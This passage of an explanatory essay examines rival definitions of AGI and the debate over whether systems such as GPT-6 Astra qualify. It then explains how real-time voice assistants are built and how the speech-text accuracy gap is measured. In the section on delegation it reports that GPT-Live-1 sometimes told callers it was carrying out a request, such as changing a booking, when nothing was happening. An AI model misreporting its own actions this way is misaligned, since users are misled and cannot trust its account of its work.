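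Whether such a collection is general depends partly on what we count as one system. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against attributing the combined abilities of several AI systems to any one of them. However, a developer could put the collection behind a single interface that passes each request to the right program, as the café assistant passes a position to a chess engine. The user would then be talking to one product that can do most jobs.

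A better question is whether the collection can take on a new job without engineers building another program. If they have to build one, the collection has many skills but little ability to add to them, which was Chollet's objection to systems that store a skill for every known task. If the collection can develop the program by itself, it can learn, and there is much less reason to deny that it is general. Nilsson preferred machines that could be taught any job to a collection of special-purpose ones, but his employment test does not distinguish between the two.

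For someone who loses a job to one of the programs, it makes no practical difference whether the programs count as one general system.

### A general system that nobody would employ

The opposite case is an AI that can do any desk job as well as a typical professional but costs $500 an hour to run. Most researchers would call it general, but it would fail a test based on the work that AI actually takes over, because few employers would use it. The Charter does not mention cost, so a slightly better version might still meet its definition, read literally.

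Now suppose the AI is cheap, but one assignment in twenty contains a serious mistake that is hard to find. This is a failure of performance, because reliability is part of doing a job well. It is also a reason not to employ the AI, because paying someone to check all twenty assignments may cost more than the AI saves.

The Remote Labor Index shows that an AI that is cheap per attempt can still be expensive per success, because it often fails. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every attempt and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, not counting what someone would be paid to pick out the good ones. The average human price was about $630. The real cost of using Fable 5 would be lower, since $150 was only the limit.

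Prices can also fall without any change in ability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. A similar reduction would cut the $950 to about $140. A system could therefore become worth employing without learning to do anything new, and it would be odd to say it had become more general.

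### Whether employment is a good measure

The main argument for defining AGI by work is that this definition tracks the consequences people care about. Most adults depend on wages, and knowing which jobs AI can do is more useful to a government preparing for unemployment than knowing whether it can rotate shapes or remember a story. The definition also directs attention to a risk raised by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022). He warns that if human-like AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive, wealth and power may become concentrated, and those without power may have no way to improve their position.

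Employment also provides evidence that is hard to fake. A model may do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar questions, but a company that replaces its accountants with an AI that does the job badly will lose money.

That evidence comes late, however, and depends on much more than ability. If the law requires a human doctor to sign every prescription, doctors will keep that task however good AI becomes. In a country without such a law, the same system might take it over. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. But the definition is then less closely tied to consequences and again depends on tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that, without evidence that AI is substituting for labour, it is unclear whether current systems meet economic definitions.

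Comparing humans and machines job by job can also lead to wrong forecasts. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, notes in work for the OECD that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. Nilsson's list includes the job of dishwasher. A dishwashing machine cannot clear a table or scrape a plate, but it has replaced a great deal of washing by hand.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complex scientific and social questions to economic ones. This is a stronger argument against making AGI the goal of research than against measuring it by paid work. Still, the measure leaves out a lot of work that takes considerable ability but earns no wage, such as raising one's own children or caring for a relative.

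The work that counts as valuable will also change as AI improves. When machines do a task cheaply, people pay less for it, so its share of the economy may shrink as AI masters it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is already shifting and that clients are asking for new combinations of skills. If "most economically valuable work" always means the work that people are still paid to do, AI could take over one occupation after another and never reach the threshold. Fixing the list of jobs at a particular year, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, would prevent this, but the list would gradually become outdated.

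## Whether general AI already exists

Whether AGI exists depends on which of these definitions is used. On the Levels of AGI grid, the chatbots of 2023 counted as Emerging AGI, but nobody has shown that any system meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AGI already exists. They claim that large language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, and that people who deny this ask more of machines than they ask of one another. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

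### The argument from behaviour

The argument starts from the premise that humans have general intelligence, so whatever it requires must be something an individual human can have. It can't require perfection, because experts make mistakes, or mastery of every subject, because nobody has that. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, the authors also see no reason why a machine should have to work like a brain or surpass humans. They require breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

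The next premise is about evidence. We do not look inside other people's heads to check that they understand things. We infer it from how they talk, behave and solve problems, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines in the same way, and they sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
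- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judge that the leading models have reached the first two. Very few humans reach the third, so they do not require it.

Critics have disputed each of these steps. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran questioned the first in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The article sets aside the view that nothing has general intelligence, humans included, as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Goldfeder and colleagues hold roughly that view, so it is less disconnected than the article suggests. But setting it aside seems reasonable, because most people who ask whether AGI exists want to know whether machines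 now have what people have.

Daniel Story, another commenter, found a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Later they dismiss the objection that some of those tasks need a body, saying it reflects a bias towards humans, but their own definition uses humans as the standard. They point out that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. That is true, but the alien might still be unable to do many things that people can. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related criticism that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Their examples are better evidence that language models have a broad kind of intelligence than that the models can do almost everything a human mind can.

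The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He writes on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could answer anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He also denies that treating machines differently is a bias. A quick look is usually enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, he argues, but not if you know that many people have been working hard on convincing imitations.

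In principle, no conversation could expose Maudlin's table, because it has an entry for every possible input. He accepts that such a table might be larger than the visible universe, but replies that language models show how small an unintelligent system can be and still give good answers. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A system of realistic size has to answer unfamiliar questions by some means other than lookup. Maudlin is still right that a machine's origins affect what its behaviour shows, which is a good reason to test it on tasks unlike anything in its training.

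### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

The *Nature* article, in an opening quoted by the website Conffab (2026), cites a March 2025 Turing test in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an interrogator used a split screen to chat by text with a person and an AI model at the same time, knowing that one of them was a machine. After five minutes, or 15 in a separate replication, the interrogator had to say which was the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and others paid volunteers recruited online.

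Interrogators who couldn't tell the model from a person would pick it as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of its conversations, more often than they picked the real people. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%, a difference from the real people that was not statistically significant.

Both models had instructions to play a particular human character and write in that character's style. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the study (not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article), says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes humans make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

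The scores of the weaker systems support him. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 21%, even though only GPT-4o can translate, write code and explain tax law. The test is therefore a very poor measure of breadth.

This weakens Chen and colleagues' case only slightly, because they put the Turing test in their lowest tier and there is plenty of other evidence that current models can hold an adequate conversation. Their case depends much more on the expert tier.

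### Benchmarks and what lies behind them

*Nature* later published a short reply. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the original article confuses success on benchmarks with general intelligence. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models.) They accept that a generally intelligent system would presumably do well on benchmarks. But each benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and training on similar questions can inflate the scores.

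They also argue that two systems can produce the same answers in different ways. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people often became less confident or declined to judge. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the input included a statement that the matter was uncertain.

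This finding is useful, but it does not show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence, because the models' overconfidence is itself behaviour. The experimenters discovered it by looking at more than the final rating. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which judges an agent entirely by its results, and this is in some tension with their argument.

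Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Chen and colleagues answer that profitability might result from general intelligence but isn't part of what defines it. Productivity, like employment, also depends on much more than what a model can do.

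Critics also say that people who claim AGI has arrived have changed the meaning of the term. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, it originally meant flexible competence that transfers to new situations, and the economic definitions came later. Goertzel and Pennachin's book does use the term in that original sense, but Gubrud had already defined it in 1997 in terms of industrial and military work. The history therefore does not show which definition is right.

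### Errors, learning and goals

Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard reliability as central to general intelligence, but language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that models make quite different kinds of mistakes than people do. Another commenter on Daily Nous adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

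The reply shows that a system can make mistakes and still be intelligent, but not that models are as reliable as people. Reliability depends on how often a system is wrong and whether anyone can tell when it is. Both matter a great deal if the question is how well a system performs, and not only whether it is intelligent.

Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects to the way models learn. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, and that it would learn and reason better than a human despite being more compact and having read far less. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

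The answer works for skill at chess, but not for intelligence as Chollet defines it, because he would rate the faster learner higher. More evidence about models would not resolve this disagreement. Even if it were settled how much data a model used, Bach and the *Nature* article could still differ on whether the amount matters. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 do weaken the claim that current systems learn new tasks only slowly, although Astra had an enormous amount of training beforehand.

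A separate complaint is that language models stop learning when their training ends, apart from what they can keep in notes or the current conversation. David Duffy, another commenter, compares this with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that makes it very hard for people to form new memories. We would not say that a patient with the syndrome has lost general intelligence altogether. The comparison is a good reply to the view that one missing ability makes a system narrow, but it helps less in judging whether a model can do a job.

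Goertzel, who has been using Astra, tells Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is a weak objection to calling a system AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet almost anyone's definition. He doesn't say that Astra can do that much, though. Chen and colleagues would probably respond to the second remark by asking how many people have the kind of creative spark he means.

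Finally, some critics think that a system must form its own goals to be generally intelligent. Will Conner argues on Daily Nous that it must be able to adopt new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively. The article he criticizes accepts that current models do not do this as humans do, but compares them with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. Conner objects that this merely restates the article's view. The example has some force because the oracle does seem intelligent, but it would not count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter because it is not highly autonomous.

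### Brockman, Huang and GPT-6 Astra

Company executives have made the same claim with much less argument. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI was here, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected it to remain uneven in ability but to manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, he went further, saying that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

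Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, not a report that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI. In an interview quoted by the AGI Society, Brockman was less guarded and said he personally thinks "we're there".

On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had given a definition earlier in the year, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. He meant an AI agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. One successful app would be very weak evidence of an agent's range.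 Nvidia also profits from enthusiasm about AI because it sells AI chips.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such failures would show that Astra does not match every human ability, but they would not refute Brockman's claim, since he expects AGI to be jagged, or the *Nature* argument, which does not require universal competence.

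The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

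Some famous proposed tests had no results for Astra. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Another older proposal, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home, which a language model without a robot body cannot attempt.

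The Society's warning against crediting one system with the abilities of several came from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a proposed proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check, so it was poor evidence that Astra was AGI. Other mathematicians still had to scrutinise the proof.

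### The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus had a more specific test to offer. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress, agreed on ten tasks that AI might or might not be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide them roughly by the kind of person who could do them:

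| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write an engaging obituary without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
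| The most capable humans | write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries; translate written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Ten separate programs would not count. Developers may adapt a system to each task, but only within reasonable limits, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

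Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, but fewer than eight would not necessarily be evidence against it. A system that completed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the four hardest, which hardly any human could manage. Forrester fairly notes that several of the tasks seem to describe superintelligence. Chen and colleagues would put at least the Nobel-quality discovery in their superhuman tier, which they do not require for AGI.

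The tasks also remained largely untested. In a post quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that he would like to see whether it could make progress on any of them and that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at one. Two of Astra's results come close. It quickly learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but to meet the terms of the bet a system must learn almost any new video game. It also helped formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, but under a later clarification of the bet a system must formalise 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

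### Whether the question has an answer

One response to this disagreement is that AGI is a vague term, but vague terms such as "city" and "adult" can still be useful. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but they think we can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have it, and pocket calculators, which do not.

On this view, the argument has understandably become more heated as AI has improved. People did not need to know exactly where the line was when AI was far from it, but the exact position matters more as AI gets close, especially if crossing the line has practical consequences.

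Vagueness is only part of the problem. Bach measures generality by how efficiently a system learns, while the *Nature* article measures it by what a system can do, so a more exact threshold on either scale would not bring them to agree. If everyone used the same scale and disagreed only about the threshold, they could report where each system falls on it.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, shows mathematically why even a single scale needs more detail than most claims provide. Generality becomes the average performance that a system can expect on tasks drawn from a stated mixture:

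G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here A is the system and B is its budget of resources, such as time and computing. The symbol τ stands for a task, μ for the mixture from which testers draw the tasks, and Π for how well the system does a task within its budget.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on tasks that take an hour and 0.1 on tasks that take a month. If 95% of the tasks in the mixture are short, its average is 0.86. If only half are short, the average falls to 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.8, the system counts as general on the first mixture but not on the second. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI with no stated mixture or budget is undefined rather than false.

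Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. But for an average like this one, that can happen only to a system very close to the pass mark. When scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the weight from one kind of task to another changes the average by at most 0.01. Systems far above or below the mark would keep their status, so there can still be clear cases, as the defenders of the vague term say.

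Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They argue that the shared word creates an "illusion of consensus", in which people believe they share a goal when they do not. They also argue that it encourages "generality debt", in which developers who say a system will be able to do anything can put off deciding what it should do and how to test how well it does it. They recommend that researchers choose specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

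This is good advice for planning research. A hospital would learn more from a test of how well a model reads X-rays than from being told that the model is AGI. But the lack of an agreed definition does not by itself justify dropping AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that "privacy" and "fairness" are also contested, and that disagreement about privacy can be healthy because it lets the idea adapt to new circumstances. Their case therefore depends on their other claim, that talk of AGI makes research worse in practice. If the field wants a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

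*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, proposes keeping the term but settling the definition, the tasks, the human comparison group and the rule for certifying success before anyone judges a system. It also raises the questions of who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from the verdict and who may change the rules later. To show why this matters, the paper uses several definitions and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if the definition requires only "many tasks", but it fails on the ten-domain score and on Chollet's definition.

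One author chose and rated the definitions, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would rate them the same way. At least one rating seems too generous. Chollet's definition gets the top mark for how easily people can turn it into a test with an agreed outcome, but ARC Prize did not take Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. People could therefore agree on the score and still disagree about whether Astra had met the definition.

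Setting the criteria in advance would still have improved the arguments of September 2026, because Brockman and Huang would have had to say what they thought Astra had achieved. The right criteria also depend on their purpose. As the June proposal notes, a regulator who wants to act early may reasonably accept some false alarms, but people settling a dispute need a definition that independent experts would apply the same way.

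## How real-time multimodal assistants work and how well they perform

A *real-time multimodal assistant* takes in speech, camera images and text and answers aloud at the pace of conversation. The assistant in the café has to recognise speech in a noisy room, interpret the camera images, work out when the speaker has finished, and answer almost at once. Most of the tests behind the claims of September 2026 used typed questions instead. Developers build these assistants in several ways, and the design affects what the assistant can perceive and how well it reasons.

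Suppose the person in the café is learning chess. She holds a piece in front of the phone's camera and says "This is the queen?", with her voice rising at the end. A friend says "No, the king" before she has finished, and someone starts a coffee grinder behind them.

### Cascades

The oldest design is the *cascade*, a chain of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis. The original voice mode of ChatGPT worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A small program called a turn detector usually decides when the chain should start. In the café, each part passes on less than it received:

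| Step | Receives | Produces | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn detector | sound from the microphone | a decision that she has finished | the end of her question, if she pauses |
| Speech recognition | a recording of her turn | "This is the queen" | her rising tone, the friend's words or who said them, the grinder |
| Language model | the transcript and a camera image | a written reply | which moment "this" referred to, if the words and images have no shared timing |
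| Speech synthesis | the written reply | a voice | any tone or emphasis that the text does not convey |

A good recogniser might add the question mark, and some can label different speakers. But the language model receives only the transcript. If the transcript reads like a statement, the model may congratulate her on knowing her pieces. It would probably correct her if it could see that she was holding the king.

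The steps also take time. Suppose the turn detector waits for half a second of silence, recognition takes 0.3 seconds, the language model needs 0.7 seconds to begin its reply and synthesis takes 0.3 seconds. The user would wait 1.8 seconds for the first word. Developers can overlap some of the steps, but if they shorten the silence, the assistant will interrupt anyone who pauses briefly to think. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe this as the basic difficulty with turn detectors, which cut the user off if they trigger too soon and make the response feel sluggish if they trigger too late.

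An important advantage of cascades is that developers can use any text model as the language model in the middle, including the best one available, and replace it without rebuilding the rest of the system.

### Native speech models

A *native speech model* takes in and produces audio directly, without needing a text transcript in between. In the café, the audio it receives would include her rising tone, the friend's remark and the grinder, although the model might not make good use of them. It could also control how its voice sounds.

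OpenAI's GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, made this design widely known. OpenAI reported that the model answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. ChatGPT's earlier cascade averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

Working directly with sound also brought new risks. A model that can tell voices apart might identify a speaker, and one that generates sound might imitate someone's voice. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for both risks before releasing its audio features.

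Advanced Voice Mode, the version of ChatGPT built on this approach, used a single model without an intermediate transcript, but it still relied on a turn detector. It waited for silence before answering, so a short pause or a background noise could still trigger a reply at the wrong moment.

### How sound and images become tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so a native speech model must turn sound into tokens and back. It does this with a *neural audio codec*, a network that compresses sound into a series of numbers and can rebuild something close to the original from them.

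Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, is a good example because its workings are public. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) calls it the first open-source dialogue system of its kind that could run in real time. Moshi's codec, Mimi, divides sound into 80-millisecond frames and describes each frame with eight tokens, according to *RetroThinker* (2026). One second of sound is therefore 12.5 frames, or 100 tokens.

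The same speech takes far fewer tokens as text. Someone speaking at 150 to 180 words a minute says 2.5 to 3 words a second, which is three or four text tokens at roughly 1.3 tokens per English word. A ten-second question would be about 1,000 tokens as sound but 30 to 40 as text.

Each of the eight tokens comes from its own codebook, a list of sound patterns. In a residual codec such as Mimi, the first token gives a rough approximation of the frame, and each later token describes some of the error that remains. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Mimi's data rate as 1.1 kilobits a second. At 100 tokens a second, that is 11 bits per token, enough to pick one of 2,048 patterns. Because this compression is heavy, a native model also loses some detail, though it keeps much more of the voice than a transcript does.

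Processing speech takes a lot of computation because of the extra tokens. Moshi reduces this by using two networks. A large one, with 7 billion parameters, runs once per frame, or 12.5 times a second, and a smaller one then generates that frame's eight audio tokens. If the large network generated every token itself, it would have to run 100 times a second.

For images, a common method cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers that the model can process along with text. A picture 224 pixels wide and high, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Developers usually call these lists tokens too, although they don't necessarily come from a fixed codebook. If the system shrinks a large photograph first, small features may disappear, such as the cross that distinguishes a chess king from a queen.

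An assistant can handle live video as a series of still pictures. At one picture a second, the video would add 196 tokens a second in the example above, and the model would miss anything that happened entirely between two pictures. The programmer Simon Willison tried ChatGPT's live camera in December 2024, when OpenAI introduced it. In *OpenAI: Voice mode FAQ*, he describes showing it his chickens and telling it their names, after which it could identify each of them later in the conversation.

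### Listening while speaking

A *full-duplex* model can listen and speak at the same time, as people do when they interrupt. Moshi does this by processing the user's audio, its own audio and the text of what it is saying as parallel streams. Every 80 milliseconds it takes in the latest part of each stream, predicts the next piece of its text and then produces the next piece of its speech. It keeps doing this when nobody is talking, and must also learn when to produce silence.

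In the café, the model would therefore receive the friend's words even if it had begun to answer, and it could stop and take them into account. A turn-based model would need another program to detect the interruption and stop the model.

Moshi's text stream, which its developers call its "inner monologue", is meant to help the model produce sensible sentences. Moshi still counts as a native speech model because the stream is not a transcript of the user. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compared models that generate only speech with matched models that also write text internally. The internal text made their speech considerably more coherent, as measured by how well another language model could predict it, but the speech-only models were better at keeping the same speaker's voice.

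Moshi's theoretical response time is 160 milliseconds, the length of two audio frames, and in practice it responds in about 200 milliseconds on one graphics processor. But its answers score only about 30 out of 100 overall on VoiceBench, a collection of nine tests of spoken question answering, reasoning, instruction following and safety.

OpenAI brought full-duplex conversation to ChatGPT in July 2026 with a family of voice models called GPT-Live. The voice model itself decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, with no separate turn detector in the audio path. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is talking. Linguists call this a *backchannel*, a short sign of attention that does not claim the turn.

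A long conversation eventually contains more text and sound than the model can take into account. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI then gives a second copy of the model a condensed version of the conversation while the first copy keeps talking. When the second copy has caught up, it takes over without a gap. An hour-long conversation that seems to be with one model may therefore involve several copies, and the later ones may have only a condensed version of its beginning.

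### Passing hard questions to a slower model

A voice model has little time to think before a pause becomes awkward. GPT-Live deals with this by *delegation*. Its voice model keeps the conversation going and relies on a stronger model, GPT-5.5 at launch, for requests that need a web search, longer reasoning or work with other software.

If the person in the café asked whether she could still save her game, the voice model might say that it was checking, send the problem to the stronger model and report the answer when it arrived. OpenAI loads the conversation into the stronger model at the start of the call so it is ready when a request comes. It also keeps the two processes separate, so a slow search delays its result but does not interrupt the voice.

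OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that the GPT-Live voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence and cannot run code themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 did substantially better than Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions. But the company tested GPT-Live-1 with a GPT-5.5 model in the background, so the result does not show how many of the questions the voice model could have answered alone.

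Delegation can also bring back one of the weaknesses of a cascade. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes the stronger model in the version for software developers as "a backend text model". That model is therefore likely to have less information than the voice model about how something was said. For example, the voice model may detect that a caller sounds frightened, but the text model receives that information only if the voice model, or the software between them, puts it into words.

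The voice model also has to recognise when to pass a request on. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that developers complained that GPT-Live-1 sometimes confirmed a request aloud without doing so. The caller would then believe that the assistant was changing a booking when nothing was happening. A single model doing both jobs could also confirm a request without carrying it out, but dividing the work adds another point of failure.

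### The leading assistants in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* listed three ways to talk to ChatGPT. Only one of them was essentially a single model, and it was also the only one with live video:

| Voice option | How it works | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | a cascade that transcribes speech before answering | no live video |
| Advanced | one model for understanding and producing speech, with turns | live video and the user's screen, in the mobile apps |
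| Live | a full-duplex voice model that delegates harder work to other models | images the user attaches, but no live video or screen sharing |

OpenAI planned to retire Standard and Advanced on 11 December and move their users to Live. Unless it added video to Live first, ChatGPT would become better at conversation but lose its live camera, and the person in the café would have to attach a photograph of the chess piece. OpenAI's newest voice models did not handle speech, live images and text together, although one of its older models did.

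For paying customers, Live used GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI introduced in October. Live could also search the web, remember things from earlier chats and use connected apps. OpenAI designed it mainly for one person at a time and warned that it might respond when people were speaking to each other.

OpenAI also sells voice models to developers. In May 2026, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* introduced GPT-Realtime-2, which handles audio and reasoning in one process, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. It also accepts images. Developers can set how much it reasons, and the default is low so that it responds quickly. It is closer to a single model than GPT-Live is, but OpenAI has not published its architecture, so outsiders cannot confirm how it works.

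Developers can connect GPT-Live-1, a voice model, to a separate background model: GPT-6 Astra for difficult requests, a cheaper model for routine ones, or another company's model. Two phone assistants that use GPT-Live-1 can therefore differ a great deal in how well they reason. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for the voice model, and the developer pays for the background model separately.

Competitors include Google's Gemini Live and xAI's Grok Voice series. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes models from both companies in its tests of native speech models, which it defines as models that support audio input and output. A product that fits this definition may use more than one model, since GPT-Live-1 is ranked together with the background model it uses.

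### The same questions in text and in speech

The *modality gap* is a model's accuracy on text questions minus its accuracy on the same questions in speech. If a model answers 90% correctly in text and 75% in speech, its gap is 15 percentage points. A model with no gap is equally accurate in text and speech, but it may still be poor at reasoning.

Speech is harder than text for several reasons. According to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), some researchers attribute the gap to the length of speech sequences and how thinly they spread meaning, as the figures for Moshi illustrate. Others have found that models represent speech and text in similar ways but with different strengths. Further training on speech may also make a language model forget some of what it knew. To reduce the gap, some developers train the model to answer speech much as it, or another model, answers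 the same words in text.

*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) tested several open models from 2023 and 2024, including GLM-4-Voice and Qwen2-Audio, and found that all of them performed significantly worse with speech than with text. The models used quite different methods to convert speech for the language model, so the problem was not confined to one design.

The gap between speech and text also depends on the questions. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four more recent models all still did worse with speech. It tested one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The model's accuracy was 12.8 points lower with speech than with the original text. A cascade, which transcribes the speech first and gives the model the transcript, recovered 7.5 of those points and left a gap of 5.3.

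However, models are sometimes more accurate when they listen directly than when they use a cascade. On SpeechMMLU, a spoken test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-Omni did worse when the questions were transcribed first. On 2,420 questions where the sound itself could matter, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with audio than with text alone, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. Some of that advantage came from how the models formatted their answers. But text can also leave out information needed to answer a question, such as the tone that shows whether a speaker is being sarcastic.

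Big Bench Audio offers the clearest evidence of progress. Artificial Analysis released it in December 2024 and asked, in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), whether the simplicity of native speech models reduced their performance. It contains 1,000 spoken questions, 250 from each of four categories of BIG-Bench Hard. In one category, the model must judge whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Artificial Analysis recorded the questions in 23 synthetic voices, and another AI model marks the spoken answers against the correct ones.

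GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% on this test at its "high" reasoning setting, up from 81.4% for its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*. The number of wrong answers fell from 186 to 34. Some of the improvement probably came from better reasoning rather than better listening. Both scores are for speech alone, so they don't measure the modality gap directly, but GPT-Realtime-2's gap would be at most 3.4 points, if it answered every question correctly in text.

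The best models now have only a small gap on short, clearly spoken reasoning questions, whereas the open models of 2023 and 2024 all had a significant one, but the gap has not closed in general. Qwen2.5-Omni's 12.8-point gap came from the same family of questions, so the leading commercial models are ahead of at least some open ones.

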